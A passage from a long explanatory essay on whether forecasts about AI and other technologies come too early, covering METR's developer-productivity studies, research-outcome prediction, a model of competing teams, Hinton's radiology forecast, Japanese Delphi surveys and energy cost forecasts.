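| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

So a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers afterward believed it had taken about 80. The measurement is rough because it covers only 16 people. The true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, though even a 2% slowdown is far from the saving they forecast.

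The developers could not easily learn from the experience because they did each task only once, so someone who fixed a bug with AI never saw how long the fix would have taken without it. They may also have confused effort with time, since some said that working with AI was less tiring. The error resembles the memory account of the planning fallacy, in which people misremember how long work took, except that here the developers misjudged the effect of a tool. They were quite good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with correlations between forecast and actual times of 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't.

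The developers, who were closest to the actual tasks, made more accurate forecasts than either group of outside experts, even though the experts had a description of the study and were paid according to their accuracy. The developers missed by 43 percentage points, and the machine-learning experts, some of them from leading AI companies, missed by 57. The machine-learning experts were not noticeably better than the economists. They were predicting other people's work, so their error wasn't the planning fallacy either. They overestimated what AI could do in that setting, and their familiarity with the technology did not correct this.

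The experiment used the AI tools of February to June 2025, which are now well out of date. METR (2026) reported in February on a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first experiment, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, or with a slowdown of up to 9%.

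METR regards these figures as unreliable and thinks the true time savings were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, especially as the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken.

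The follow-up therefore means that the 2025 slowdown is no longer a guide to what AI tools do now. The finding that developers misjudged the tools they had in early 2025 still stands, and the follow-up does not test again whether their judgment has improved. Their forecast of a 24% saving was wrong when they made it, but it may have been about right for some of them a year later. If so, they were right about the direction of change but thought the change had already happened.

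People's own reports have since become much more favourable. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. Estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The first experiment had found developers slowing down around March 2025, though it measured speed rather than value. METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey, and METR suspects that they had the earlier results in mind. If that is the reason, knowing about a specific past error may restrain a forecast more than general experience does. Overestimating how much AI speeds up research could also lead forecasters to expect AI progress too soon, since many forecasts assume that AI will increasingly do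 the research.

### Which research ideas will work

Much of AI research is trying ideas that may not work, so the accuracy of a researcher's forecast dates depends partly on how well they can predict which ideas will. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 researchers in natural language processing (the study of AI that handles text) pairs of ideas from published papers. For each of 45 pairs, five of the researchers predicted which idea had done better on a set of standard tests. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

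Forty-five pairs is a small test, so it might have missed modest skill among the researchers, who also spent only about nine minutes on each pair. Counting only the best researcher on each topic raises their accuracy to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues chose those people by their results on the same pairs, which would make even some random guessers look good. An AI model trained on the outcomes of earlier papers got 64.4% of the pairs right, and 77% in a much larger test. This suggests that the outcomes were somewhat predictable, although the researchers did not show that they could predict them.

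The researchers in that study were judging ideas on paper, with little at stake. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas, spending about 100 hours each. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and an AI model the other 24, and each researcher received one at random within a topic they had chosen. Before the work began, reviewers scored each idea's likely effectiveness from 1 to 10. After it was done, reviewers scored the idea's effectiveness again, based on the results.

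Reviewers predicted the average score of the human-written ideas well: it was 4.83 before the ideas were carried out and 4.78 after. But the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.02, so the reviewers could barely predict which ideas would succeed. Noise probably explains part of that low correlation, since there were few ideas and reviewers differed. The reviewers were far too optimistic about the AI-written ideas, whose average score fell from 6.00 to 4.13.

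Reviewers predicting how effective strangers' human-written ideas would be were about right on average, while NeurIPS authors predicting whether their own papers would be accepted were far too hopeful. That fits the view that optimism comes from owning the project, but the two groups were predicting different outcomes, and reviewers were too hopeful about the AI-written ideas, which weren't theirs either. A proper test would have researchers forecast how well their own ideas and each other's would work, and then try all of them.

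In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to predict how 269 proposed changes would affect the performance of machine-learning systems. Three of the models had proposed the changes. The models correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 69% to 82% of the changes, and the three were no more optimistic about their own proposals than about the others'. No human researchers made the same predictions, so the study can't show whether people would have done worse.

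Poor foresight seems to be common in work of this kind. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a paper on web experiments in which companies show visitors two versions of a page, describes a test of specialists who design such pages. They picked the winning version 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% of the time when they were highly confident. At Google and Bing, only 10–20% of the experiments that experts design succeed on their main measure. The experts may not have been overoptimistic about those, however, because an experiment that takes few resources can be worth running even if it will probably fail.

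Researchers can also make up for poor foresight once results start to come in. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 24 human experts a limited amount of computing time to solve AI research problems by choosing one experiment after another. The strongest experts first repeated an experiment to measure how much its result varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. The best AI model still needed less than half as much computing time as the best human attempt to reach the same result. Choosing the next experiment well is a different skill from predicting at the outset when a project will be done, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not ask the experts for a completion date.

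### From one project to a field

Scientific training evidently doesn't remove optimism about one's own work. However, the evidence that researchers' dates are too optimistic comes mostly from the clinical trials, where delays often come from a shortage of patients. AI research has different bottlenecks, such as access to computing power, and none of these studies covered AI researchers' forecasts of when their own projects would be finished. It would be reasonable to distrust an AI researcher's date for their own next system, without assuming it is as unreliable as a trial's planned closing date.

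These findings are harder to apply to forecasts for the whole field. Among people judging work that wasn't theirs, reviewers were right on average about human-written ideas but too optimistic about AI-written ones, and the experts in METR's experiment greatly overrated the AI tools of the time. A milestone for the whole field also differs from a single project because any team can reach it. If a hospital can't find enough patients for a clinical trial by its closing date, the trial is late even if a rival hospital has already tested the same drug.

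## Why forecasting a field differs from forecasting one's own project

The argument that the planning fallacy makes AI researchers' dates too early needs four premises:

1. People expect their own projects to finish sooner than they do.
2. AI researchers make this mistake about their own projects.
3. When AI researchers predict a milestone for the whole field, they reason as if it were a project of their own.
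4. The field will not reach the milestone long before the forecaster's own project would.

Studies of theses, tax forms and clinical trials show that people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take, at least when the work is long and competes with other demands. AI researchers probably make the same mistake, though none of the studies so far compared their planned finishing dates with the actual ones. The argument is weakest where it extends this finding from a researcher's own project to the whole field. A field has no single plan, and no forecaster controls much of it. Other people do most of the work, and inputs such as computing power come from outside the field.

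### The Dartmouth plan

One famous AI forecast fits the argument because the researchers were forecasting their own project. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College the next summer studying "artificial intelligence", a term the project introduced. They wanted to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought the group could make a significant advance on at least one of these that summer. The problems were far harder than they expected, and it took more than sixty years to build machines that use language well.

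In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish plans from timeline predictions. A plan is a claim that people who take certain steps will reach a certain goal, while a timeline prediction gives a date for a milestone, regardless of who reaches it. The forum post *AI prediction case study 1* classifies the Dartmouth proposal as a plan. One commenter said the proposal resembled an estimate for an industrial project because it specified the scope, staff and schedule.

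Even so, the organisers may not have ignored the past. The post tentatively suggests that they had often turned complicated problems into simple models that worked, and assumed the new problems were of the same sort. If so, they used a reference class of problems that were too easy. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls the proposal wildly inaccurate but suggests it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time.

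### Dates without a plan

Most of the AI dates that people argue about are timeline predictions. The planning fallacy seems to arise largely from planning, and the students who predicted their finishing dates aloud talked mostly about their own plans. A researcher who expects AI to match human experts by 2035 can't plan that way, because they have no list of tasks for the whole field and can't decide what other laboratories will work on.

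A researcher may extrapolate a trend instead. The best known is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Armstrong and colleagues tested how much the law depends on particular events by imagining that history had gone differently. They found it hard to think of anything that would reliably have broken it while technological civilisation survived, except perhaps the loss of free markets. A delay in the forecaster's own project doesn't make a date based on such a trend wrong, but the date could still be wrong because the forecaster has to guess how much computing power the milestone requires.

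However, people can take an inside view of a field without having a plan for it. They can imagine a sequence of advances, such as better memory followed by more reliable agents, and find each one likely. As with the ten-step plan, the whole sequence can still be unlikely. The direction of the error may also depend on whose work is being forecast, because the students who predicted when other people would finish the computer tutorial gave dates that were too late.

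*Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) found a possible sign of the inside view in forecasts about the field. Researchers asked when human-level AI would arrive typically said in thirty or forty years. The economist Robin Hanson had instead asked researchers how far their own subfields had come in the past twenty years. Most said 5% or 10% of the way to human-level ability, with little sign of acceleration. At that pace, the rest would take 180 to 380 years.

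Grace suggests that researchers may take the inside view when asked when human-level AI will arrive, and the outside view when asked about past progress. That would mean researchers can be far too optimistic about a field they don't control. But Hanson asked only a few people, in conversation, and their answers agreed with Hanson's own opinion. Another explanation is that researchers expected a few fast subfields to produce human-level AI without waiting for the slow ones. AI has also advanced so quickly since 2015 that 180 years now looks like much the worse forecast, so if researchers did take the inside view when asked for a date, it brought them closer to the truth.

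### Steps in a row and teams side by side

The remaining premise is that the field won't reach the milestone long before the forecaster's own project would. A simple model shows how much earlier the field can reach it.

A project ends when its last step is done. If the steps follow one another, the total time is the sum of their times:

*T*(project) = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ

A forecaster can add up only the steps they know about, so every hidden step makes the forecast earlier than the event. A field, by contrast, reaches a milestone as soon as any one of its *N* teams does:

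*T*(field) = the smallest of *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*_N

Suppose a researcher expects to succeed in 5 years, but a team like theirs actually needs 40 years on average. Suppose also that 20 such teams are working independently, and that their times follow an exponential distribution. This means that a team's chance of succeeding in the next month is always the same, however long it has already worked. With an average of 40 years, that chance comes to about 2.5% a year. The expected time to the first success among *N* teams is the average for one team divided by *N*:

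40 / 20 = 2 years

The researcher's forecast is therefore 35 years early for their own project and 3 years late for the field. At least one of the teams has about a 92% chance of succeeding within the 5 years.

Now suppose that no team can make progress until computing power becomes cheap enough, which will take 10 years. After that the teams race as before, so the expected date is 10 + 2 = 12 years away, and the same 5-year forecast is 7 years early. Extra teams would barely help, because they can only shorten the part of the work that teams do separately. Even with 200 teams, the expected wait would be 10.2 years.

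The result also depends on how many of the teams are independent. If all 20 follow the same approach and it fails, they are no better than one team. With eight independent teams, the expected first success comes after 40 / 8 = 5 years, as the researcher predicted. The forecast is too early if there are fewer than eight independent teams and too late if there are more. Real AI teams use similar methods and buy similar hardware, so the number of independent attempts must be well below the number of teams.

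The exponential distribution matters even more, because it gives each team a fair chance of a quick success. That may suit a problem that needs one lucky idea, but not one that needs a long chain of steps. Suppose each team has to complete 20 steps in a row, and each step takes an exponentially distributed time with an average of 2 years. One team would still take 40 years on average, but good and bad luck tend to cancel out over 20 steps, so very few teams would finish early. The first of 20 teams would need about 25 years.

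That figure assumes the teams keep their results to themselves. If the first team to finish each step publishes it immediately, and the others can copy it at once, each step takes only 2 / 20 = 0.1 years, and the whole chain again takes 2 years. Sharing results can therefore matter as much as the number of teams, at least when the work has many steps.

| Assumptions | Expected years to first success | The 5-year forecast is |
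|---|---|---|
| One team | 40 | 35 years early |
| 20 independent teams, exponential times | 2 | 3 years late |
| The same, after a shared 10-year obstacle | 12 | 7 years early |
| 20 teams, each with 20 steps, sharing nothing | about 25 | about 20 years early |
| 20 teams, each with 20 steps, sharing each one at once | 2 | 3 years late |

In all of these cases, the researcher uses the date for their own project as the date for the field. A more careful researcher would account for the other 19 teams. If they still believed that one team needs only 5 years, and treated the teams' times as independent and exponentially distributed, they would expect the first success after 5 / 20 years, or three months. The true figure is 2 years, so this forecast is too early by a factor of eight, the same factor as in the forecast for the single project. AI Impacts suggested a similar pattern, in which the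 planning fallacy might shrink all of a group's times by the same proportion, for instance by half.

The forecast of 5 years comes out late because the researcher makes two opposing mistakes, and the second has the larger effect. They underestimate how long a team needs, which makes the date earlier, and they forget how many teams are trying, which makes it later. Someone who sees only the final date can't tell whether the researcher made both mistakes, one or neither, so it is risky to correct the date by a fixed factor taken from studies of individual projects.

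### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

The model so far ends when a team shows that a machine can do something. Many forecasts are about what happens after that, when people start to use the machine in their work.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then adding that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, found the argument compelling and recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists, which also depended on many things outside Hinton's expertise.

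Whether the five-year prediction was too early depends on the task. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. For that task, five years was too long. But most radiology models in the following years could look for only one condition in one kind of image, so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them to cover a day's work.

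AI's general ability to read scans took longer to develop. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* compared radiologists with five leading general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5, on 50 difficult cases. The radiologists did better than the models on every type of scan. On the CT cases, the radiologists got 79% right and trainee radiologists got 57%.

A specialised model did much better a year later. *RADAR* describes a system trained on more than 400,000 abdominal CT examinations that can recognise 146 findings. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 reported in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) that the system was more accurate on average than 23 of 26 radiologists who read the same 300 patients' scans. Doctors normally also have the patient's history and laboratory results, so the test covered only part of a real diagnosis. In November, *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*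 (Hollon, 2026) presented a model that interprets complete brain examinations and writes the report. It outperformed other AI models, but that doesn't show how it compares with a radiologist.

Hinton's outer limit of ten years was therefore about right for reading abdominal CT scans, while five years was too early. Both dates were wrong as forecasts about jobs. The number of practising radiologists in the United States rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, and training positions rose by a third between 2010 and 2025. The American College of Radiology reports that the number of radiologists grew 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, counted 7,469 open radiology posts in May 2026 and put average pay at $571,000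 in 2025, up 9% in a year.

These figures don't rule out an effect from AI, since there might have been even more jobs without it. The population also grew and aged, and the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 in 2010 to 11.5 in 2022. But a hospital that had stopped training radiologists in 2016 would now be short of them.

### From the laboratory to the hospital

Software for reading mammograms shows how a good result in a trial can disappear in practice. Mousa reports that in trials during the 1990s, radiologists with computer assistance were more accurate than those without it. The US regulator approved the software in 1998, and by 2010 clinicians were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics from 1998 to 2002, the seven clinics that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies and found no more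 cancer. A 2004 trial suggests one reason. Twenty breast screening specialists who read mammograms with the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while another group who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many doctors seemed reassured when the software failed to mark a tumour.

Newer models have their own problems. Accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points when a hospital uses a model trained on another hospital's scans. Makers who retrain a model to fix this need new regulatory approval. Malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Medicare and Medicaid, the US government's health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

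In the model of teams and steps, these are shared obstacles. Twenty companies might each try to build an excellent scan reader, and the capability would arrive as soon as the first one succeeded. But all twenty would then wait for the same payment rule to change. Competition speeds up use much less than it speeds up invention, so there is more reason to expect forecasts of use to be too early.

Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of staff radiologists in three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI did all the interpreting, the same workload would need 64% as many radiologists, and a 56% rise in workload would bring the number back to its original level. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that some radiologists work from home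 and do little except read scans. AI could do a much larger share of their work.

The savings from assistance are smaller. With help from RADAR, radiologists spent 30.7% less time on each case. If that reduction applies to 36% of the working day, it saves about 11% of the day. Radiologists' caseloads, meanwhile, grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The comparison is rough because the time saving comes from a test on one kind of scan. Faster reading may also have helped increase the caseload. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, reports came back in about half the time, and doctors ordered more scans.

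People still disagree about how much of the delay comes from the technology. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says that AI could replace many radiologists today if the rules allowed it. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Katz and argues that AI isn't ready to replace them on any meaningful scale. If Katz is right, Hinton's forecast was fairly accurate about the machines and failed because of regulation and payment. If Katz is wrong, the forecast was also too early about the machines, since beating radiologists on a set of test scans would be a much lower standard than doing their job.

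Hinton admitted in a 2025 interview that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too soon, but he still thought the general direction was right. The Decoder summarises the interview in *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

The mistake resembles the planning fallacy in that it left out steps, but Hinton was not forecasting a project of his own. In a book written after the conference, Gans and his co-authors listed several of the missing steps, which they expected people to keep doing for at least some years. These included choosing which image to take and deciding when to overrule the machine. Gans and his co-authors knew less than Hinton about neural networks, but they had studied what radiologists do, which was more relevant to forecasting how the technology would be used.

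Radiology may be an unusually slow case, since errors can kill patients and many organisations have to agree to changes. By Mousa's figures, machines already make 94% of content moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, and Meta, which owns both, could introduce this automation without an insurer's approval. An AI company that uses its own models to write code or run experiments faces even fewer outside obstacles. Forecasts about automating AI research therefore need to allow for a smaller gap between what AI can do and what it is used for than forecasts about medicine do.

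## Whether experts in other technologies predict too early

Hinton's forecast about radiologists is a single case, and people remember it because it went wrong. Governments have collected thousands of less famous forecasts. Japan has surveyed specialists about the future of technology roughly every five years since 1971, Germany and Britain began similar surveys in the 1990s, and many of the predicted dates have now passed. Experts have often named dates that were much too early, but in energy, costs fell faster than they expected.

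### How a survey turns opinions into a year

Most of these exercises are Delphi surveys, repeated questionnaires in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes the Japanese version, in which respondents receive a list of short statements, such as "Development of an HIV vaccine", and give the year they expect each to come true. The median, or middle, answer becomes the forecast. In a second round, respondents see the spread of the first answers and can change their own.

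Suppose five experts answer 2002, 2005, 2010, 2018 and 2040, which gives a median of 2010. If the first expert moves to 2006 in a second round and the last moves to 2020, the answers span 15 years instead of 38, but the median is still 2010. A second round can therefore make a group look more certain without changing its forecast. The median also doesn't depend on how early the earliest answer is, so one person with unusual knowledge has little influence.

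Many surveys also ask respondents to rate their own knowledge. In the Austrian survey described in *Marktnischen mit Chancen auf österreichische Themenführerschaft* (Tichy 2000), respondents did this separately for each question, so the same engineer could count as an expert on one topic and a layperson on the next. *Der Einfluss der Expertise auf das Antwortverhalten in Delphi-Studien* (2001) found that in the second round of *Delphi '98*, a German survey covering more than 1,000 topics, respondents with more expertise were less willing to move towards the average. In most fields, those with less expertise were also more likely to drop out. The final answers may therefore lean towards the views of the people who know most, which is a problem if those people are also the most optimistic.

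### Optimism among the most knowledgeable

*Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) compared a German survey from 1993 with an Austrian one from 1998. In both, the higher respondents rated their knowledge of a topic, the more optimistic they were about it. Among those with the highest ratings, people working in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration, especially about whether an innovation would be realised and who could profit from it.

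Tichy argues that the experts were too optimistic because they were involved in the work and because they underestimated how hard it is to put an innovation into practice and get people to use it. Their optimism was strongest for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones. That fits the second explanation, because the main obstacle to an organisational change is usually getting people to adopt it.

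However, Tichy compared experts' forecasts with one another, not with what happened. If the top experts say 2005, the others say 2010 and the event happens in 2004, the top experts are both more optimistic and more accurate. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of forecasts about health technology, cites Tichy's result alongside research suggesting that expertise improves accuracy. The two findings are compatible, as they were for the people folding paper rabbits, whose predictions became both more biased and more accurate with practice.

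The Austrian half of the evidence consists of grades rather than predicted dates. Working groups first picked about 270 innovations in which Austria might lead the world within fifteen years, and respondents then graded each for novelty, importance and feasibility. Someone who grades generously might give high marks both to an innovation and to their own knowledge of it. Austrian scientists as a whole also gave higher marks than business people on most questions, while business people were more positive about commercial prospects. Tichy took this as a sign that each group was rather uncritical of its own activity.

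Respondents' hopes may also affect their forecasts. About 92% of the Austrian respondents thought the proposed innovations desirable. *Desirability bias in foresight*, an analysis of six other Delphi studies, found that participants consistently gave higher probabilities to developments they wanted than to ones they felt neutral about, and lower probabilities to ones they didn't want. Further rounds reduced this bias but did not always remove it.

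Some experts may also have a reason to name earlier dates than they believe. Britain launched its Technology Foresight programme in 1994, and according to POST, the British Parliament's science office, the government meant it to tie public spending on science more closely to creating wealth. A chemist who told such a programme that a new process was thirty years away would have given it a reason to fund something else. Sincere optimism would produce the same early dates, and the survey answers alone can't distinguish the two. Getting people to connect past delays with the present case might correct an honest optimist's forecast, but it wouldn't correct the forecast of someone seeking funds.

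### What came true in Japan

The Japanese government has been surveying experts about future technologies since 1971, so their forecasts can be checked against events. The first five surveys, from 1971 to 1992, covered 4,320 topics, many of them repeated from one survey to the next. At the end of 2009, twelve panels of experts judged whether each had come true, and Yokoo reports that around 70% had, at least in part.

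That percentage does not measure how accurate the dates were. The panels did not compare predicted years with actual years, because it was often hard to say exactly when something had happened. A technology that was predicted for 1985 but arrived in 2008 would count as a success.

Still, some of the results show which way the forecasts erred. The first two surveys looked ahead only to 2000 and 2005, so any of their topics that had not happened by the end of 2009 were years overdue. Experts also predicted some developments too late. Of the topics they had expected to happen only after the assessment, 20–30% had already happened, at least in part.

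The topics that came true earlier than forecast are less impressive because they only had to be realised "at least in part". Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the 1992 survey that came true more than five years early, and the panels judged all of them only partially realised. One was AI technology that mimics the brain's thought process, which experts in 1992 had expected in 2017 and the panel considered partially realised by 2009. A stricter panel would have counted fewer topics as realised, and so fewer as realised early.

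Later forecasts placed some developments further away than earlier forecasts had. The table gives the Japanese forecasts of when there would be a way to prevent cancer from spreading through the body. Where there are two dates, experts in medicine and experts in life science answered separately.

| Survey | Expected year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
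| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |
| 2009 | 2023 | 14 |

More than thirty years of research barely shortened the expected wait. Forecasts in these surveys normally fall 15 to 20 years ahead, so the experts may have been using that range as a conventional answer for "not soon". Later panels could have looked up the earlier misses, but they do not seem to have learned much from them.

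Experts predicted cloning too late. In the sixth survey, they forecast that livestock could be cloned from body cells in 2015. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered, so the forecast was at least 18 years too late. The 1971 panel had been much closer, giving 2000 for a similar technique in laboratory animals. Yokoo blames the use of a median, which can hide the opinions of a few people who see a breakthrough coming. But nobody has shown that any of the respondents expected this one.

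A newer assessment, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), gave a similar overall figure. About 70% of its 1,596 topics had come true in full or in part. The topics included 147 from the 1992 survey that the earlier panels had judged unrealised. Researchers looked for press releases and news reports, asked experts about the doubtful cases, and then held meetings to settle them. Japan's science policy institute, which commissioned the work, published its own report, Kuroki and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (2023).

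Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, examined the 1992 Japanese survey, whose respondents ranged from specialists to people with little knowledge of the field, and concluded that groups made up only of experts would give more reliable results. Tichy instead recommends mixing people with different levels and kinds of knowledge. They disagree partly about what counts as reliable. Kondo and Hiromatsu could not have checked most of the 1992 forecasts against events, since the forecasts ran to 2020, while Tichy was worried about shared bias, which a group of experts can have even when its members agree closely.

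### Energy costs that fell faster than experts expected

Energy researchers usually name a year and ask experts what a technology will cost by then, instead of naming an achievement and asking when it will happen. The answers still imply a date, because an expert who overestimates the cost in 2019 also expects the cost to fall to any given low level later than it does.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared past forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts and others from simple models. One kind of model assumes that costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Another uses Wright's law, under which they fall by a constant percentage each time total production doubles:

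cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × (1 − *r*)^*n*

Here *r* is the learning rate. For solar panels, the average estimate in a set of studies up to 2011 was 23%, so five doublings would cut the cost by 73%. For onshore wind, the average was 12%, so five doublings would cut the cost by 47%.

The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer to it. But both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from a research institute involved in the study, gives the figure as five of the six. The researchers warn there against reading too much into this result, because the forecasts looked at most ten years ahead and the six technologies are related. A single change, such as stronger climate policy,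 could have lowered several of the costs together, so the six results are not independent.

Wind energy experts predicted cost declines roughly a decade too late. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* reports a 2015 survey of 163 leading specialists, whose median forecast was that the cost of wind energy would fall by 24–30% by 2030. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) reports that between 2014 and 2019 the cost fell by 28–36% for onshore wind and 28–49% for offshore wind. Costs had therefore fallen about as far by 2019 as the experts had expected by 2030. They even fell below the level that the experts had given only a 10% chance of being reached.

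Greentech Media's *Wind Experts Think Prices Will Fall Faster Than Official Models Predict* reported at the time that these experts expected a faster fall in prices than in most of 26 recent published forecasts. Even their relatively optimistic forecast was too cautious, so officials who had pushed the dates back to allow for optimism would have made it less accurate.

The experts predicted the growth of turbines more accurately than the fall in costs. By 2019, 31% of the way through the forecast period, turbines had grown by 44–48% of the amount expected by 2030, or about one and a half times the expected pace. Costs had fallen about three times as fast as expected. Wiser and colleagues suggest that the experts underestimated competition. Many governments had replaced fixed payments with auctions, which put pressure on prices, and the growing market led companies to industrialise the foundations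 and installation of offshore turbines. Cheaper finance and materials explain only a small part of the error. Like the wind experts, Hinton knew the technology well and was less reliable about the institutions around it, but in wind power the institutions sped up change.

Wiser and colleagues also checked which experts had been most accurate. For offshore wind, they were the ones the researchers had classed as leading experts. For onshore wind, they were people with broad knowledge of whole systems or several regions, rather than specialists in one component. The type of organisation they worked for made no difference, although it did in Tichy's comparison. But costs fell faster than almost anyone expected, so the more optimistic experts were bound to score better, and they might have scored worst if progress had been slow. The study also did not ask people outside the industry the same questions,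 whereas a 2022 forecasting tournament on climate technology did.

The experts may have had a social reason for caution. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy costs at Imperial College London, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though solar costs have fallen that fast. The hope of funding pushes forecasters the other way, toward early dates. Underestimates also seem to have persisted after researchers noticed them. According to *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

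### Which technologies beat their forecasts

Some of the difference between these results comes from the choice of technologies. A Delphi list includes ideas that never work, and any date predicted for one of those is too early. A study of costs can include only technologies that were built and sold, because only those have actual costs on record. Energy forecasts would therefore look less prone to early dates than the Japanese ones even if both groups of experts were equally good at forecasting.

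The direction of the error also depends on the technology. Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021) report in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* that forecasters in the previous decade overestimated how far the cost of nuclear power would fall and underestimated the fall for offshore wind. They cite research showing that costs fall faster for technologies that are small, cheap, simple and made in large numbers. A factory that makes a million solar panels has many more chances to improve its process than a company that builds one reactor every few years. Offshore turbines are large, so size is not the whole explanation, but a wind farm uses many copies of the same machine.

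Experts may be able to judge a design's complexity and need for customization better than they can judge its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate these two features, and researchers then look up how quickly costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. When they tested this on solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. They already knew how those three had turned out, so this was an easier test than a real forecast.

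A forecast is also harder to get right when it depends on one particular method. Japanese experts expected large solar cells made of amorphous silicon to turn more than 20% of sunlight into electricity by 1998, and later by 2004. The 2009 panel judged that this still hadn't happened. Over the same decades, solar power became far cheaper using other materials, so a forecast of cheap solar power could be right whichever material succeeded. In the fourth and fifth Japanese surveys, the panels blamed around 30% of the failures on the arrival of an alternative technology, which may have met the same need.

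Experts also often predict too early when a technology needs public works or agreement between many organisations. In Japan, forecasts about energy and transport had low success rates. Experts expected a system to control traffic across a large city by 1983, and the next four surveys postponed the date to between 1996 and 2003. Only one or two of the energy and space topics that experts in 1992 had placed after 2010 came true early, while 29 of the 46 in life science did, at least in part. Yokoo thinks experts assume that problems in biology take a long time. Yokoo also thinks Delphi surveys are poor at anticipating sudden advances. But forecasts of a treatment to stop cancer from spreading, also a problem in biology, were repeatedly too early. Such a treatment has to work reliably in patients, while a laboratory has to clone a sheep only once for that forecast to come true.

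Forecasts about AI fall on both sides of these divisions. When the forecast is for any system to pass a certain test, any method will do, one success is enough, and developers can run the same kind of experiment thousands of times. Experts' dates were too late under similar conditions. A forecast that one company's chosen method will succeed, or that hospitals and courts will hand over their work to machines, is more like the forecasts for the amorphous solar cell and the traffic system.

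## Whether people closer to AI give earlier dates, and why

In Tichy's surveys, specialists who said they knew more about a technology were more optimistic about it. Comparisons of AI forecasters sometimes show the same pattern and sometimes the reverse, partly because "expert" covers very different people. A researcher trying to build AGI, a professor who studies machine translation and a journalist who writes about computers may all predict when human-level AI will arrive, but only the AGI researcher is forecasting anything like their own project.

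### Comparisons that disagree

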